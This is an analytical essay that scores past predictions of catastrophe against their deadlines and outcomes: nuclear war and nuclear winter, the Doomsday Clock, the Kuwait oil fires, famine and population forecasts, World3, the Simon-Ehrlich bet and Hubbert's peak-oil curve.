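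That condition seems to have held, though this is debatable. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) recounts. The ban could count as the token Snow had asked for, in which case his certainty never applied. But underground tests continued, the Soviet arsenal kept growing, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Yet by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident or in war. Snow's prediction was also smaller than the lists suggest. He foresaw some explosions and called them a disaster, but didn't say that civilisation would end.

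Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that nothing could prevent a nuclear war was as definite as Mueller says. It gave no date, so strictly speaking it has not failed, although the Soviet Union no longer exists. Jonathan Schell was more careful in *The Fate of the Earth*. He accepted that nobody could know whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but argued that even a small chance of extinction was too much because humanity would have no second chance.

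| Claim | How firm | What was to happen | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1945 | Certain | Extinction | None, but "close at hand" | Failed on any ordinary reading |
| Russell, 1950 | Almost certain, with an escape clause | Extinction, collapse of civilisation or world government | End of 2000 | Failed |
| Russell's tightrope | Probabilistic, without a figure | Nuclear war | About two hundred years | Open |
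| Snow, 1960 | Certain, if the arms race went unchecked | Some nuclear explosions | End of 1970 | Failed, if the condition held |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | Certain | Nuclear war | None | Has not happened |
| Schell, 1982 | Conditional on a war, and only possible then | Extinction | None | Untested |

Only two of these six familiar claims have a date that has passed, and only one of those two mentions the end of humanity. A thorough search of newspapers and speeches would presumably find more expired predictions.

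Many members of the public were pessimistic too. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984 that nearly four in ten Americans, and about half of those under thirty, thought all-out nuclear war likely within ten years. Those people were wrong, but they were a minority of respondents. Their prediction is also hard to score, because one person may use "likely" to mean 51% and another 90%. Polls like this are more useful as evidence that Morgenthau's view was not eccentric than as extra cases.

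### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock often appears alongside these predictions. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago, introduced the clock in 1947. A board of experts now decides each year how close to midnight to set the hands. On 27 January 2026 it moved them from 89 seconds to 85, the closest they have ever been. The *Bulletin*'s *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists reasons including the nuclear arms race, climate change, AI and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural controls on growth.

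The magazine describes the clock as an indicator of "the world's vulnerability to global catastrophe", which is not a forecast. Scoring a forecast requires an event and a deadline, and ideally a probability. The clock specifies no event or probability, and its seconds do not represent actual time, so it sets no deadline. News organisations disagree about what midnight means. WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) defines it as the point at which humans have made Earth uninhabitable, while The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) takes it to be a state of extreme danger and not an actual apocalypse.

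The Doomsday Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026). That setting was mostly about nuclear war, while today's also covers climate, biology and AI, so the change since then does not show how much the nuclear danger has grown. The settings also did not reflect the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The clock stood at seven minutes both before and after the crisis, and the next move, in 1963, was back to twelve. Counting almost eighty years of settings as a string of failed predictions is a mistake, though the magazine that sets the clock did much to encourage it by choosing a countdown as its symbol.

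### The 1983 model of nuclear winter

Claims about smoke come closest to a scientific case for extinction by nuclear war. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that fires after a large nuclear war would put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere. This would cut the sunlight reaching the ground at noon in summer by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not calculate the effect on temperatures.

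Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so in *Nuclear winter*, which *Science* published in December 1983. Scientists call the study TTAPS, after the authors' initials. They adapted models they had developed for volcanic dust. In a *Parade* article also titled *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that their results for major eruptions agreed well with the measured cooling, which was generally a fraction of a degree.

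The calculation's main scenario is a war in which the two sides explode 5,000 megatons of weapons, starting fires that produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke. A little over half of the smoke comes from cities and suburbs, and about a third from wildfires. Roughly 5% of it goes straight into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out.

The next step is to work out how much light gets through. Physicists measure the opacity of a layer of smoke by its optical depth, τ, and the share of a direct beam of light that passes through is

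e^(−τ)

An optical depth of 1 lets through 37% of direct sunlight, and a depth of 5 lets through less than 1%. The TTAPS scenarios gave depths between about 0.5 and 20, which lasted three or four weeks. Some scattered light also reaches the ground, and the team estimated that average light levels would fall to a few percent of normal in many exchanges of several thousand megatons.

Land that receives so little sunlight cools quickly. In the main scenario, temperatures on the northern continents fell to about −23 °C, and the interiors cooled by up to 35 °C. The model was crude, as its authors acknowledged. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air under average annual sunlight. It treated land and ocean separately, with only a rough correction for warmth from the oceans.

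*Nuclear Winter* concluded in its abstract that cold, darkness and radioactivity "could pose a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". The biologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues went further in a companion paper, writing that they could not exclude human extinction. Both claims are about what might follow a war if one occurred.

### From winter to autumn

More detailed studies soon gave milder results. In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated that a 6,500-megaton war producing 180 million tonnes of smoke would cause 10 to 20 °C of cooling, though the smoke in its scenarios ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model in which winds carried heat inland from the oceans and rain removed smoke. They thought the result would be more like autumn than winter, and that the apocalyptic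 conclusions of the first studies had a vanishingly low probability. They still expected damage to harvests that could starve people far from the fighting.

The TTAPS team maintained that little had changed. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues reported some corrections that weakened the predicted cooling and others that strengthened it. Estimates of some fuels, such as construction timber, had fallen to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But the team now thought that a tonne of fuel would produce five or six times as much soot, the blackest part of the smoke, and that rain would immediately remove at most 10 to 25% of it, compared with the 25 to 50% of smoke they had assumed in 1983. Overall, they expected land in the northern mid-latitudes to cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, compared with an average for land of 10 to 25 °C in the original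 study.

Those averages are close, so the team had a point. But a summer 15 °C colder than usual is very different from months at −23 °C. Such a summer would ruin harvests across the hemisphere, but people could survive in many more places. The revision therefore weakened the case for extinction much more than the case for famine.

Some critics had already rejected the theory. Russell Seitz's *Wall Street Journal* article *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986) grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb" as a discredited idea. Seitz began with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. It was fair to hold Sagan to that standard. But Seitz treated a corrected estimate of what a war would do as if it were a predicted event that had failed to happen.

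### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991 Sagan made a related forecast that could be checked against events. Iraq was threatening to burn the 363 productive oil wells in Kuwait, which it had occupied. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), Sagan explained that soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises, a process called self-lofting. He wrote that smoke might cover South Asia, and perhaps 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere, and bring droughts and summer frosts. He compared the dimming to the effects of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which had led to crop failures and famine. "We cannot be certain", he admitted, but he thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough to affect war plans. He was less guarded on television, where, according to Discover (1992), he said that serious suffering, especially in South Asia,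 "seems to be in the cards".

Iraqi forces then met the condition by setting fire to 610 wells, tanks and refineries as they left. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) describes how two research aircraft sampled the smoke in May and June 1991. Near the fires, only about a tenth of the sunlight passed through the thickest parts of the plume, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the Asian monsoon did not fail, and the effects on the rest of the world were probably insignificant. The fires produced about a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions, and the smoke was paler than expected. It never rose above 6 km, well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 km in that region. The particles also collected water easily, so clouds and rain would have removed them within days.

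Other scientists made more accurate forecasts. The British Meteorological Office and researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California expected only a small effect on global temperatures, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*. Sagan's forecast therefore belongs on the list of failures, but the list should note that it concerned a regional famine and that he presented it as a serious risk.

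It is less clear how much this counts against nuclear winter. Turco told Discover that the comparison was "irrelevant", because the oil fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full-scale nuclear war would. But he had used the same methods with smaller inputs, and some of those inputs were wrong. Burning pools of oil in Kuwait turned 1.6 to 2.8% of their fuel into soot, while the nuclear winter calculations assumed 3 to 10% for petroleum, the source of about a third of the soot in those calculations. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the assumed emissions might be too high.

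The height of the Kuwait smoke is weaker evidence, since scattered well fires are much less intense than a burning city. It does show that smoke doesn't always lift itself into the stratosphere. But Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires lifting itself deep into the stratosphere in 2017.

### Smaller wars and the 2025 review

Research had nearly stopped by the end of the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Toon and colleagues considered a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb over cities. Alan Robock and colleagues then used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot from such a war. In the simulation, average global temperature fell by 1.25 °C and rainfall by about 10%, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years.

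In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires themselves for a similar war. In their simulation, less than 250,000 tonnes of soot rose above 12 km, and they found no statistically significant change in climate. When they instead assumed 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, the simulated climate cooled by up to 2 °C. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the effects of soot in the stratosphere, but they disagree by a factor of more than twenty about how much would get there, which depends on how cities burn. Reisner's team based its fuel estimate on a US suburb, which critics consider a poor stand-in for a dense South Asian city.

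In 2019, Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the TTAPS exercise for a war between the United States and Russia, using modern climate models. In their simulations, which assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The "nuclear autumn" work therefore did not settle the question, although this result again depends on how much soot the researchers assumed.

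The National Academies reviewed the field in 2025 at the request of Congress but did no modelling of their own. They judge that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. They also point out that plausible wars are now far smaller than those in the early studies, and their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also calls the science unresolved and adds that nobody can test it directly.

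### When the condition never comes true

The absence of a nuclear war is often taken to have discredited all of this, but it bears on only part of the claim. The chance that nuclear war will cause extinction is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(war) × P(extinction | war)

The last term is the probability of extinction if there is a war. Decades without a war are evidence about P(war) but not about the last term, because we would expect the same peace whether smoke from burning cities would kill everyone or only spoil a few harvests. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is therefore 1. The exception would be if fear of nuclear winter had prevented the war, a possibility that the Pentagon refused to rely on in 1985.

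Thompson and Schneider's better model is a reasonable ground for doubting Ehrlich's claim about extinction, as is the fact that the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low. The peaceful passing of 1984 is not, because the claim was about what could follow a nuclear war. A list of failed predictions should therefore exclude nuclear winter and Schell's warning about extinction, but include Sagan's forecast for Kuwait, because the fires it depended on did burn.

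### What to do with near misses

Near misses complicate coding these cases as simply war or no war. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later Soviet accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the weapon, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

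On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

The simplest rule is to score a prediction of war as a failure whenever there was no war. Coders can apply it to everyone alike without arguing about what might have happened. Anyone whose date has passed can find some sign that they were nearly right, so if coders excuse near misses, they will soon have no failures to count. The Millerites did something similar when they decided that Christ had begun his work in heaven. A near miss may also be evidence of safety, since Petrov was there to judge whether an alarm made sense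 and did so.

One argument for giving these predictions partial credit is that luck may have helped prevent war. If Kennedy's odds were about right, the peaceful end of the crisis was only somewhat more likely than the alternative, and someone who had warned of a serious risk of war in the 1960s understood the situation better than someone who had seen no danger. Yet if we score predictions only by outcomes, the person who saw no danger gets full marks. Snow has an especially good claim to credit because he named accidents as a cause. In January 1961, within a month of his address, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to arm it.

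It is hard to decide how much weight to give a near miss. Suppose Petrov had reported an attack, and three more safeguards, such as ground radar and the judgement of the country's leaders, stood between his report and a Soviet launch. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of war would have been 1 in 1,000. If his report would have frightened everyone above him, the safeguards were not independent and the chance was much higher. Historians cannot estimate this chance very precisely. A near miss for nuclear war is also not necessarily a near miss for human extinction.

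Recording outcomes and near misses separately is better than giving forecasters partial credit for near misses. The 1983 near miss does not support Morgenthau's claim, because he said that nothing could prevent the war, and if Petrov's decision did prevent one, Morgenthau was wrong. Near misses matter more for assessing the hazards than for scoring forecasters, because an estimate based only on the number of wars would treat October 1962 like any other month of peace.

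## Collecting the cases: famine, population and running out of resources

Forecasts of famine and shortage can be checked against the harvests, deaths, metal prices and oil production that statisticians record every year. This makes them easier to score than forecasts of a nuclear war's effect on the climate, which nobody can measure without a war. Some of the famine and shortage forecasts were badly wrong, though most of the forecasters were predicting something smaller than the end of the world.

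### Malthus's two ratios

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, supplied much of the reasoning in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). An unchecked population, he argued, grows by a constant factor, because each new generation has children of its own. He took the factor from the United States, where numbers had been doubling about every 25 years. He supposed that the food supply could at best grow by a constant amount, equal in each 25 years to the whole of the present harvest. If both start at 1, then after n periods of 25 years

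population = 2^n and food = 1 + n

After 225 years (n = 9) there would be 512 units of people and 10 units of food. That food could not support that many people, so something must stop population from growing that far. Malthus distinguished "positive" checks, which raise the death rate (famine, disease, war), from "preventive" checks, which lower the birth rate (mainly late marriage).

Michael Fumento, in a column for RealClearMarkets, calls this formula "absolutely baseless". The criticism is too harsh on the first ratio, which Malthus took from American figures, but fair to the second, for which he had very little evidence. Over the next two centuries the world's population grew from about one billion to more than eight billion, and people on average ate better.

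Malthus doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions. He thought population had pressed against the food supply throughout history and that the checks on its growth were already at work, so his claim was about how poor people live rather than about a future catastrophe. He gave no date, and later writers added the deadlines.

### Famine by 1975

In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They argued that population was exploding in poor countries while farming there stood still, and that only the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina grew much surplus wheat. They predicted that a "Time of Famines" would be well under way by 1975, and that the United States could not feed everyone even if it farmed all its land. They proposed that Washington use triage, sending nothing to countries they judged beyond saving, including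 India and Egypt. The worry had some basis, since India had imported about ten million tonnes of grain in 1966 after a drought.

The next year, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who later warned about nuclear winter, reached a far larger audience with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. The book begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In The Conversation's *A long fuse*, the historian Derek Hoff writes that it sold more than two million copies and that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

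The first edition, as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve in the 1970s. In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s", extending the deadline by ten years within three years of the first edition. He added that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve each year in the 1970s, and that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".

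Serious famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and other places in those two decades, and historians' estimates of the deaths add up to a few million. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That figure covers forty years rather than twenty, and it must include a great many people who died of infections after chronic malnutrition had weakened them. It is hard to refute because nobody keeps official statistics on such deaths.

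His claim about the death rate is much easier to check, and it was wrong. According to Reason, the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. A young population has a low death rate for reasons unrelated to food, but age structure doesn't affect life expectancy, which rose from 57 years to 73. Farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s. Reason also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries dropped from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The 8.2% figure is the United Nations estimate for the whole world, including rich countries, so the true fall in developing countries is somewhat smaller.

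The Paddocks were closer on the date than their reputation suggests. Bad harvests in 1972 started a world food crisis, wheat prices roughly tripled, and several poor countries were short of food by 1974. But prices later fell, and India, which the Paddocks had thought beyond saving, went on to feed more than twice as many people.

Both books treated farming in poor countries as nearly static just when Indian and Pakistani farmers were starting to plant high-yielding wheat (whether those seeds averted a famine or show that none was coming is a separate question). They also assumed that birth rates would stay high. Ehrlich knew about the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families that had accompanied industrialisation in Europe, but he wrote that there was "no sign" of it in most poor countries. He compared people who celebrated small drops in the birth rate to someone who announces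 spring when the temperature rises from five below zero to three below in late December. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around the time his book came out and had halved by 2018.

Dividing the world's food by the world's population is also a poor way to predict a famine. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1981 that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had left labourers without wages while the price of rice shot up, and they starved because they could not afford the food that was available.

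### "Premature"

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to the notice *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences (2026). The *New York Times* wrote above its obituary that he had faced criticism when his predictions "proved premature". A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), asked which predictions those were, since England still exists and Americans are living longer than ever. (Ehrlich had once said he would take even money that England would be gone by 2000.)

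Other obituaries were kinder, though seldom about the forecasts. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, presents him as a man who thought scientists had a duty to speak out. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits him with alerting the public to real problems, but says that putting population above everything else influenced oppressive policies. The dispute was still going in December, when the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in an article also called *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a tribute in a leading scientific journal that had called him a "visionary". She was angrier about his support for compulsory sterilisation in India than about the dates in his forecasts.

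"Premature" is a bad word for a prediction with a deadline. If someone predicts that hundreds of millions will starve by 1989 and they don't, the prediction was wrong, and a famine in 2060 would not change that. Calling it early repeats what the Millerites did when their deadline passed in March 1844. The word could apply to Ehrlich's more general claim that no rate of growth can go on forever. That claim is true, but it has no date and nobody denies it.

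Some of the critics' evidence needs the same care. Fumento lists 65 million starving Americans among Ehrlich's specific claims, but the number appears to come from a fictional history that Ehrlich wrote in 1970 as if looking back from 2000. *The Population Bomb* also contains scenarios that the Ehrlichs presented as stories to help readers think. In 2009 they admitted that these had been "way off, especially in their timing", but complained that people judged them as forecasts. That complaint is fair for the scenarios, but not for the book's opening page, which presents nothing as hypothetical.

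He made more extreme predictions elsewhere. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* quotes him as predicting that by 1985 enough people would have died to reduce the population to "some acceptable level, like 1.5 billion people", which would have meant the death of more than half of humanity. In a 1970 CBS broadcast quoted by RealClearMarkets, he said that "the end" would come within fifteen years, and defined it as "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". This prediction, whose deadline passed in 1985, is the nearest he came to predicting the end of the world in the full sense.

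### Populations that would vanish or explode

Demographers had made the opposite mistake a generation earlier. In 1933, women in England and Wales were having only about three-quarters of the daughters needed to replace themselves. If that continued, each generation would be a quarter smaller than the last, and a population of 40 million would fall to about 15 million in a century. The statistician Enid Charles, whose book *The Twilight of Parenthood* came out in 1934, also calculated that if birth and death rates kept falling as they had recently, England and Wales would have fewer than 5 million people by 2035.

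England and Wales now have about 62 million people, so Charles's projection for 2035 is already clearly wrong. Her arithmetic was sound, and she presented the figure as what would follow from an assumption. But she had mistaken a few unusual years for the start of a permanent trend. Many couples had only put off having children during the Depression, and there was a baby boom after the war.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues ran a curve in the other direction in 1960. They noticed that the human population had not grown at a constant percentage rate. It had grown faster as it got bigger, perhaps because people who can communicate help each other to survive. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of people N, then

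dN/dt = aN²

and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. Fitting a slightly more general version of this equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is the middle of November 2026. They chose Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

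The formula matched two thousand years of historical population estimates to within about 7%, and it worked for another thirty years after that. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and there were about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the actual population of fewer than 8 billion.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called von Foerster "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Von Foerster was at least partly joking, and his claim depended on population continuing to grow as it had. He and his colleagues proposed preventing this outcome by reducing the average family to just over two children. The world average is now about 2.2, without the central control they imagined. DeGeurin's *Popular Science* article *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry, as Charles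 did, about too few births.

### How World3 produces a collapse

The Ehrlichs and the Paddocks argued from a few trends. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more ambitious and used World3, a computer model of the whole world economy. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book and built the model for the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists.

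The model keeps track of several stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down over time. The main ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, persistent pollution and non-renewable resources. In simplified form, three of the equations are

dP/dt = births − deaths

dK/dt = investment − K/L

dR/dt = −uP

where P is population, K is industrial capital, L is the average life of a machine (14 years in the main run), R is the remaining stock of resources and u is the amount each person uses in a year, which rises with industrial output.

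Two of the feedbacks are self-reinforcing, since more people have more children and more factories make more machines. Others slow growth. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) highlights one in which industrial output causes pollution, which lowers food production and so slows population growth. In the standard run, which assumes no great change in policy or behaviour, the resource feedback takes effect first.

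In the model, industry needs only 5% of its capital to extract resources as long as more than about 60% of the original stock remains. After that the share climbs steeply, and it reaches half when 30% is left. Capital that goes into mines and wells cannot build new factories, so investment falls below depreciation and the stock of capital shrinks. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food per person falls too. The birth rate adjusts slowly, so people go on having children for a while before deaths overtake births.

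In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, industrial output and food per person peak in the early decades of this century, and population peaks a few decades later. The run assumes that the world had enough resources in 1900 to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. When that stock is doubled, growth continues a little longer until pollution ends it. The book deliberately leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and keeps the dates vague. It concludes that if existing trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years and probably suffer a sudden decline in population and industry.

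*The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted a collapse within a hundred years, so the prediction does not expire until 2072. It was also conditional, because the book said that holding population and capital constant would avoid the collapse.

Critics who say that the book has already failed usually mean something else in it, a table of how long known reserves of various minerals would last. If a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r, it will last only

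T = ln(rs + 1) / r

The Limits to Growth calculated that known oil reserves would last 31 years at constant consumption, but only 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9% a year. It repeated the second calculation with five times the known reserves and got 50 years, to show that with exponential growth, five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long. People who say that the book predicted the end of oil in 1992 are using only the 20-year figure. The Limits to Growth did expect consumption to keep growing at 3.9%, but it has since grown at about a third of that rate, and there was still plenty of oil in 2022, when the 50 years were up.

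### Fifty years of data

*Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* mentions studies that found the data since 1972 consistent with the book's main results. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, made the best-known of these comparisons in 2008 and repeated it in 2014. He found that the real figures were closer to the standard run than to the runs in which technology or new policies prevented a collapse. Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, used newer data in a 2020 study and found that the closest fits were a run with double the resources and a run with very rapid technical progress. Growth stops within about twenty years in both, but only the first ends in a steep collapse.

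In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model by running it repeatedly with different parameter values and keeping the set that best matched the historical data. The recalibrated model showed the same overshoot and collapse a few years later than before, with higher peaks for most variables. The parameters that changed most were the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm, and the time it takes to build on land.

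The early objections to World3 still apply. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus complained that the model from which it developed had no prices to make people economise on scarce materials and very little supporting data. The same year, a group at the University of Sussex found that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely by assuming that resource discovery, recycling and pollution control also improved exponentially. Christopher Freeman, a member of the group, called the model "Malthus with a computer". Assuming endless exponential improvement is no better founded than assuming none, but the exercise showed that the collapse depended on an assumption about technology rather than on the computing.

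The later comparisons are also weak because nearly all their data come from years when everything was growing, and the model's runs differ little in those years. World3 is built so that resource scarcity hardly affects anything until about 40% of the stock has gone. Data from before that point are therefore almost useless for estimating the size of the stock, which determines the date of the collapse. Nebel and colleagues fitted the rising half of the curve more closely, but that doesn't solve the problem. *The Limits to Growth* should therefore be recorded as "open", because it is several decades too early to count it as a failure or a success.

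### The bet

The economist Julian Simon thought the whole approach was mistaken. When a material gets scarce, its price goes up, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less, or find a substitute. He expected that the price would usually end up lower as a result. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. If the total was above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was below, Ehrlich would pay. The terms favoured Ehrlich, who could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The metals had lost 58% of their real value while the world's population grew by about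 800 million.

Simon won clearly, but he was lucky in his dates. Commodity prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and a recession followed. Even Fumento, a friend of Simon's, thinks people make too much of the bet and that Ehrlich would have done much better from 1970 to 1980. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran it in 2010 for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy answered that inflation-adjusted prices are the wrong measure. They divided the price of each metal by wages to get the hours of work needed to buy it, and found that Simon wins most of the time by that measure. Both results can be right, since wages have grown faster than most other prices.

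None of these studies has much data. A century contains about a hundred overlapping ten-year periods but only ten separate ones, and a single war or recession affects many of the overlapping periods at once. In *Better Lucky than Good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jason Grabowski analysed the bet as a financial contract and also attributed much of the result to luck.

Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends, including rising temperatures and shrinking tropical forests. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have won many bets on welfare but lost many of the fifteen he was offered. The first bet, on metal prices, was a reasonable test of a claim about running out of metals, but its result is not evidence about famine, let alone the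 survival of civilisation.

### Hubbert's curve

Oil is the resource for which forecasters have had the most explicit mathematics. M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in 1956 that production in any region must rise from zero, reach a peak and return to zero. He drew his first curves by hand and later used the logistic function. If Q is all the oil extracted up to year t,

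Q(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

U is the total that anyone will ever extract, including what has already gone. T is the year of peak production, when half of U has gone. The last parameter, k, is the percentage rate at which production grows in the early years, and it sets how steep both sides of the curve are. Annual production is the slope of this function:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Production grows at first because a bigger industry finds and pumps more oil, then slows as the remaining share, 1 − Q/U, shrinks. Production peaks at kU/4.

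If the United States has a total of 200 billion barrels and production grows at 6% a year early on, peak production is 0.06 × 200 / 4 = 3 billion barrels a year. In 1956, Hubbert predicted that the peak would come in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels and about 1970 if it was 200 billion. The dates are close because production was growing exponentially, so raising the total by a third delays the peak by only ln(4/3)/0.06, or about five years.

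American production did peak in 1970, at about 3.5 billion barrels a year. This made Hubbert famous, and his forecast should count as a success. People tend to forget that he also predicted world production would peak around 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 the world produced about twice that, and output was still rising. He had assumed that the world would only ever extract 1,250 billion barrels, and it has already extracted more.

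Others brought the method up to date. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1998 that conventional oil production would start to decline before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, divided both sides of the production equation by Q:

P/Q = k − (k/U)Q

If the theory holds, a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line that meets the horizontal axis at U, so one can read off the total from past production alone. Deffeyes seriously predicted that world oil production would peak in 2005, and jokingly gave the date as Thanksgiving Day, 24 November.

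American companies then learned to get oil out of shale, a dense rock, by drilling horizontally and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. US production had fallen to 5 million barrels a day by 2008. In 2018 it passed the record set in 1970, and by 2024 it was above 13 million. Hubbert's U was much larger than anyone could have estimated from the old production figures. The straight line had projected how much oil people would extract if prices and methods stayed the same, but both changed.

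Campbell and Laherrère may have been right about conventional oil, which was their subject and excludes shale. The International Energy Agency said in 2010 that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. But Campbell and Laherrère also expected the decline to bring lasting shortages, which did not arrive. Adam Brandt tested Hubbert's theory in 2007 on 139 oil-producing regions. A bell-shaped curve often fitted reasonably well, although simpler curves sometimes fitted better and production usually fell more slowly than it had risen. Hubbert's method seems to describe a single region under stable conditions quite well, but to be unreliable for the world, where price and technology can change how much oil can be recovered.

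### How few of them foresaw extinction

| Claim | What was to happen | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles, 1930s | England and Wales shrink to under 5 million, if rates keep falling | 2035 | Not due, but out of reach |
| Hubbert, 1956 | World oil production peaks | About 2000 | Failed |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | Humanity crushed by its own numbers, if growth continues | 13 November 2026 | Condition not met |
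| The Paddocks, 1967 | Famine in several poor countries, then much worse | 1975 | Partly right at first, then wrong |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises | End of the 1970s, later the 1980s | Failed |
| Ehrlich, 1970 | The planet can no longer support humanity | 1985 | Failed |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Sudden decline of population and industry, if trends continue | 2072 | Open |
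| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Conventional oil production declines | Before 2010 | Disputed |
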